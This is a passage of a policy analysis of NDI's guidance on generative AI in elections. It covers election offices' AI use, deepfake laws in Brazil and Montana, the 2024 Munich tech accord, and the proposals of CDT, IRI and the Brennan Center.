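NDI sees little risk when election staff use generative AI for notes, scheduling and routine documents, provided the office has written rules. These should, for example, bar staff from entering sensitive election data into a chatbot and require a person to review what it produces. Automatic translation could make official statements available in more languages at little cost.

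An official chatbot for voters is riskier. Like any other chatbot, it can invent answers and work better in some languages than others, and voters may reasonably take its answers as the election commission's own. Depending on the contract, the vendor may not tell the commission what voters ask or how often they get a wrong answer. NDI also doubts that many people would use a special election chatbot when they already have a general one.

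Some election bodies have looked into AI for drawing up budgets, distributing resources and predicting where trouble might occur. NDI warns that a generic model won't know the country's circumstances, while a model built on national records will repeat the gaps in those records. Such forecasts often don't require generative AI at all, which makes the first of NDI's questions the most useful:

- Could a simpler, more transparent tool solve the same problem?
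- Which procurement documents are public, and how does the office stay independent of the vendor?
- How does the office test and audit the tool, and can observers watch?
- Who reviews the output, and who answers for a mistake?
- Does the model use or learn from voter data, and do voters know?

Observers need to ask about AI early, because election offices often choose technology long before a campaign begins. They can get most of the evidence from interviews, budgets and procurement files.

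NDI describes two limits on these checks or on the technology itself. Most large models are proprietary, which makes them harder to audit, but anyone with access can still compare a tool's output with known correct answers. A commission could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. It would then control updates and keep its own logs, but it might still not know what the model was trained on.

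The other limit is political. NDI gives the examples of redrawing electoral districts and processing candidates' nominations, which often go wrong because someone in power wants an unfair result. Better software can reduce clerical errors, but it can't make those in power willing to run a fair process, and it might even make a biased decision look neutral.

### Do election offices already use generative AI?

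When NDI wrote the guide, it found "few strong examples" of election bodies actively using generative AI. Material from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, suggests that this was roughly right for voting and counting but underestimated use in office work and communication.

International IDEA's *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?* reports that a third of the organizations at five regional workshops already used AI in election work. That figure includes civil society groups and every kind of AI, so it doesn't contradict NDI. An International IDEA survey is more direct evidence, because election bodies in Africa, the Asia-Pacific and the Balkans reported using generative chatbots to educate voters in several languages.

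Such reports need checking. International IDEA's account of the workshops describes the voter chatbot of Mexico's National Electoral Institute as AI-powered, but Mechanics of Democracy Lab's *Country Profile* of Mexico, also by International IDEA, says the chatbot has no AI components and gives preset answers. The institute would like the chatbot to cover more of the country's nearly 300 languages, but has held back because language models tend to invent more answers in languages with few speakers.

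The institute does use AI elsewhere. It receives as many as 2,000 letters a day, and its lawyers use AI tools to sort them and draft replies, which they review before sending. It also publishes AI-generated images on social media. In 2025 it caused controversy by posting a TikTok video with an AI voiceover that sounded very similar to the voice of a local musician who had recently died. Partly because of this, the institute decided to require internal approval for AI tools.

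Other cases are at an earlier stage or involve different technology. South Africa's commission requires pilot tests and a financial case for new AI tools, according to Mechanics of Democracy Lab's *Country Profile* of South Africa. International IDEA's *Strategic and AI-supported electoral communication for IHEC, Iraq* reports that Iraqi election staff practiced drafting voter messages with AI in September 2026.

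Albania tested AI in vote counting during partial mayoral elections in 2025, though it used image analysis rather than a generative model. According to International IDEA's *From pilot to policy*, the system read ballots as staff held them up, in 3% of polling places and alongside the normal manual count. It worked well at first, but later in the night tired staff held ballots up too briefly and the system counted some votes twice. It also missed valid ballots whose markings had faded from handling. These problems support NDI's insistence on pilots, since a short demonstration probably wouldn't have revealed either one.

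Few offices seem ready to answer NDI's questions. International IDEA reports that fewer than one in five respondents at the workshops said their organization had an internal ethics or human rights review for new technology, even as vendors were offering election bodies language models and chatbots. Australia is further along. International IDEA says government agencies there, including the electoral commission, must publish regularly updated statements on which AI tools they use and why. Observers in other countries usually have to piece that information together themselves.

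### Observers' own use of AI

Many observer groups are experimenting with generative AI for recruitment, outreach and their own methods. In the primer, NDI advises them to set rules first, think through the ethical issues, understand how generative AI differs from other machine learning, and tell the public how they use it. In the guide, NDI says the subject is worth exploring but focuses on monitoring instead.

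That is a sensible way to limit the guide's length, but it leaves out a practical problem. Testing chatbots in several languages produces hundreds of answers, and a small group will be tempted to let AI grade them. De la Fuente and colleagues used AI in two ways. For the practical questions, a language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then coded the answers themselves. For the false claims, a model coded the answers and analysts reviewed a 5% sample, from which they estimated that the model was between 92% and 100% accurate. That sample was only 30 of 600 answers, so the estimate is shaky. Observers would do better to use the first method, especially in languages where the grading model may be as weak as the chatbots it grades.

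## What does NDI ask of governments, companies and civil society?

NDI asks for few new laws. It argues that human rights treaties already cover most of the harm generative AI can do to an election, and it mainly wants governments, companies and election bodies to be more open.

The central text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most governments have ratified. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and share information. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the treaty and publishes its interpretations as "general comments". NDI bases its case for informed voters and fair competition between candidates partly on General Comment 25, which covers voting and standing for office. It takes the principle that public institutions should generally be open about electoral information from General Comment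 34, which covers freedom of expression.

None of these texts mentions AI, and NDI doesn't think they need to. A false notice about the polling date does voters the same harm whether a person wrote it or AI generated it. In its 2024 primer, NDI therefore says that existing standards on information manipulation also apply to AI content. Observers can hold a government to promises it has already made, without waiting for legislators to agree on a definition of deepfakes.

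The argument is weaker against companies, because the treaty binds states. General Comment 34 says governments must protect people from private actors who interfere with these freedoms, but the committee can't make a company change its chatbot. NDI concedes in the primer that companies had no outside incentive to follow democratic design principles, except under the European Union's AI Act.

Article 19 also limits how governments may respond. They can restrict expression only through law, and only when necessary for a purpose the treaty recognizes, such as protecting other people's rights.

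### NDI's requests

NDI's requests are scattered through the guide, and some are only implied by its criticisms.

| Addressee | Request | How firm is it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Favor transparency and disclosure, and restrict content only where this is lawful, necessary and proportionate | Principle, with no model law |
| Companies | Share aggregate usage figures, including figures on election questions | Firm, but with no format or deadline |
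| Companies | Apply election policies equally across languages and markets | Implied, since NDI tells observers to record unequal enforcement |
| Companies | Work with election experts | Implied by NDI's complaint that they have done little of this |
| Election bodies | Put key election data online | Firm, with a list of data |
| Civil society | Base recommendations on observed use, teach voters where to find reliable information, and build coalitions | Practical advice |

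Observers can measure how often a chatbot is wrong, but only the company knows how many people asked it about the election. NDI says companies "should feel obliged" to provide these usage figures for the public good. It doesn't say what a group should do if a company refuses a request for them.

NDI asks election bodies to publish key dates, official decisions, campaign finance disclosures, polling station lists and results from each polling station. If a chatbot can't find this information at the official source, it will take it from somewhere else. The outdated candidate names in the Sri Lankan test support this. But publishing the information isn't always enough, as the six models showed when they all made the same mistake about Pennsylvania mail ballots.

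In its primer, NDI raises the harder problem of countries where the election body itself is not credible, but it doesn't return to this problem when it asks for open data. A chatbot that repeated false official results would score well on a simple accuracy test and still mislead voters.

NDI's main advice to civil society groups is to write about how people actually use AI rather than how they might. It also advises them to give their findings to the companies as well as the public, because a company may then fix a fault before the vote. NDI expects them to find allies among journalists, who don't want to report fake events, women's groups, civic technologists and election officials. They can also seek changes that don't require legislation, such as a code of conduct for campaigns.

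NDI's March 2024 statement is much vaguer. In it, NDI supports "responsible regulations", media literacy and ethical guidelines for AI in politics, but doesn't say who should write the guidelines or what they should contain.

### Deepfake laws and the risk of censorship

Most laws on election deepfakes either ban materially deceptive media about candidates, outright or for a set period before the vote, or allow altered media only with a label. The label can be text on the screen, a spoken disclaimer or data embedded in the file. Candidates can often sue for damages or ask a court to block the material, and regulators may be able to order platforms to remove or label it.

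NDI says India, Brazil, several US states and members of the European Union have such rules. When it wrote the guide, the rules were too new for it to judge whether they worked. It warns observers against recommendations that an authoritarian government could use to silence critics, particularly where the state controls the media and people get independent news only online.

Brazil combined both forms in the campaign for its election on October 4, 2026. *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote* (Mann, 2026) reports that the court's rules included a ban on deepfakes, mandatory labels for AI content and new duties for platforms. A blackout on AI-made material also began 72 hours before the polls opened, according to *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação* (Yuge, 2026).

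Brazil's electoral court found the ban on deepfakes hard to apply. It moved to expand its rules after an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro was used in campaigning to get around a communication ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*). Days later it defined deepfakes and decided that the most talked-about one of the election didn't meet the definition (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*). More than 50 cases could depend on the ruling, including some about invented polls or videos that simulated political support (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*).

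Campaigns therefore learned only about a month before the vote what the court would count as a deepfake. That is a problem under NDI's own standard, because a restriction isn't fully lawful if people can't tell what it forbids.

In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government used AI to alter photos of state candidates on flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law, and the official who enforces campaign rules opened an investigation. The committee sued, and on September 16, 2026, a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

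The injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, a former Republican legislator named Dan Bartel. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that it cleared the way for ads they planned to use in legislative races that fall. Officials could still enforce the law against everyone else, so for at least part of the campaign the committee was exempt from a law that still applied to its rivals. This is an odd result for a law meant to keep elections fair, but it comes from the limits on the court's order.

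The flyers also support NDI's view that the technique matters less than the deception, because anyone with an ordinary photo editor could have added a pride flag.

Neither case shows a government using a deepfake law to silence its critics. In Montana, an independent judge intervened before the general election. In Brazil, the court that wrote the rules also interpreted them, so voters had to rely on its independence. NDI's warning matters most in countries where voters can't rely on independent judges.

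### What happened to the Munich accord?

In February 2024, technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The 27 signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X. According to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, they made eight commitments:

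- Develop technology to reduce the risks from deceptive AI election content.
- Assess their models for these risks.
- Seek to detect such content on their platforms.
- Seek to address it appropriately.
- Build resilience across the industry.
- Tell the public how they deal with it.
- Keep working with civil society and academics.
- Support public awareness and media literacy.

Several of these promises required companies only to make an effort. The accord also covered just audio, video and images, so it didn't apply to a chatbot that gave voters a wrong date in writing.

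NDI concludes that companies "struggled to meet many of these commitments". It says platforms didn't consistently identify AI content or enforce their labeling rules, and that many were rewarding people who make AI content while cutting back on moderation and fact-checking.

The best independent assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), but it measures what companies reported, not what they did. Signatories had three chances to describe their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two, and only six companies used all three. On average, the companies' reports addressed about two-thirds of the commitments.

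The Brennan Center accepted what the companies wrote without checking it, because the accord had no agreed measures and gave outsiders no right to audit. A company may have done good work and reported it badly, or done poor work and reported it well. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the companies broke their promise of transparency than that they failed to keep their other commitments. The AI Forensics study of TikTok and Instagram better supports NDI's criticism of labeling, although it covered only three European countries.

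The accord applied only to 2024 and seems to have no successor. The Munich Security Conference held a roundtable on the accord's future in February 2025. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (June 2026), 24 American civil society groups were still asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to its terms for future elections.

Individual company policies have partly filled the gap in the United States. In March, Warner (2026) wrote to companies again with a list of measures for the midterms. One that would be especially useful to observers is a rapid-response channel through which media and civil society groups could check suspicious items with a company's own detection tools. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that by June, OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for the midterms and Google had updated its elections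 page. Microsoft had apparently not updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy.

These plans do little for most of the observers NDI works with. OpenAI and Anthropic both use voting information from Democracy Works, an American nonprofit, and OpenAI's arrangement with the Associated Press for election results covers the United States and Brazil. The accord, despite its weaknesses, addressed elections worldwide.

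### More specific proposals

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, gave AI developers 22 recommendations in July 2024. *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024) sorts them into usage policies, product changes, enforcement and transparency. They focus mainly on American elections, but several turn NDI's principles into steps a company could take.

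CDT describes three ways for researchers to get usage data. Users could donate their chats to a collection that the company opens to vetted researchers, or share them directly with a researcher through a technical interface. Failing that, a company could tolerate browser extensions that let users pass on their data. CDT also wants companies to publish transparency reports at least quarterly in major election years, including the number of user requests that broke the rules and the error rates of the company's filters. An observer group could copy CDT's proposals almost word for word.

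CDT also recommends that chatbots not use their memory of a user's earlier chats when they answer political questions. Otherwise a chatbot might tell people what they already believe, and researchers would struggle to notice because each user would get a different answer. Personalized answers could also make the observers' results in NDI's own test differ from what voters see.

Other recommendations conflict with NDI's principles. CDT would bar users from campaigning with generative AI, at least for a time, although Harper acknowledges that it could help a challenger compete with a well-funded incumbent. He also suggests that companies might have to ban realistic images of political figures more broadly if they can't tell deceptive ones from harmless ones. NDI tells observers to be careful with anything that limits candidates' right to compete for votes, and it treats satire as legitimate.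 NDI's caution here is better suited to countries where the ruling party already dominates television.

CDT and the American civil society groups also disagree about how much a chatbot should tell voters. CDT wants developers to test answers to common election questions and direct users to authoritative sources. Verified Voting and the other signatories want chatbots to decline questions about when, where and how to vote, and to send people to election offices or trusted nonpartisan sources. NDI doesn't choose between these approaches. Declining such questions prevents invented answers, but it helps voters less where the election office's website is out of date or its staff are partisan.

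*Democracy in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), a white paper from the International Republican Institute, came out of a working group of more than 20 experts, including Maurice Sayinzoga of NDI. It quotes NDI's Julia Brothers in support of campaign codes of conduct and work with watchdog groups. The paper deals with democracy in general, so much of its advice is about how governments and civic groups should use AI themselves. For instance, it suggests that civic groups plan for the possibility that an AI tool will leak their data.

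IRI goes further than NDI on enforcement. It tells civil society groups to check which laws already entitle them to company data, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to open some data to selected researchers. For governments, IRI lists outside audits, legal demands for access to a company's controls against misuse, and fines that rise with the seriousness of the harm. Like NDI, it advises governments to check what existing law covers before writing more.

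### Is transparency enough without enforcement?

The Brennan Center concludes from the Munich accord that voluntary promises can't replace enforceable rules and outside oversight. It proposes that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, which a board of academics and civil society experts would supervise. NDI agrees that voluntary commitments have no real enforcement unless companies put pressure on one another. But it doesn't ask for binding rules on companies. The main reason seems to be that it worries about censorship.

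The worry is justified for powers such as ordering the removal of "deceptive" videos, which officials could easily use to silence the opposition. It applies much less to fining companies that withhold usage figures, since that gives officials hardly any control over what citizens say. NDI could therefore ask for binding disclosure by companies with little risk to free expression, and leaving this out makes its requests weaker.

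NDI is too confident, though, when it calls transparency and accountability "very difficult to exploit for the worse". A rule that requires every speaker to label AI content or attach a name to it could expose an anonymous critic or provide an excuse to prosecute a satirist. *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) describes the Montana law as requiring disclosures, so that law was partly about transparency. Disclosure duties are safest when they fall on the companies that build and distribute the tools.

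Binding rules also depend on a government's leverage over companies. The EU can threaten a large company with serious fines, but a small country where the company has no office may not be able to. Observers there may have little leverage besides publicity, so NDI's advice to test several chatbots and publish the comparison is sensible.

How much NDI's requests achieve will depend partly on whether observers collect evidence to support them. The guide's two main case studies show that its methods are practical, but they don't show whether citizen observers will use them, because the studies predate the guide and neither AI Forensics nor Democracy Reporting International is a citizen observer group. That evidence would have to come from national groups that apply the guide in elections from 2026 onward. NDI has set up an online document for new case studies and updated tools.
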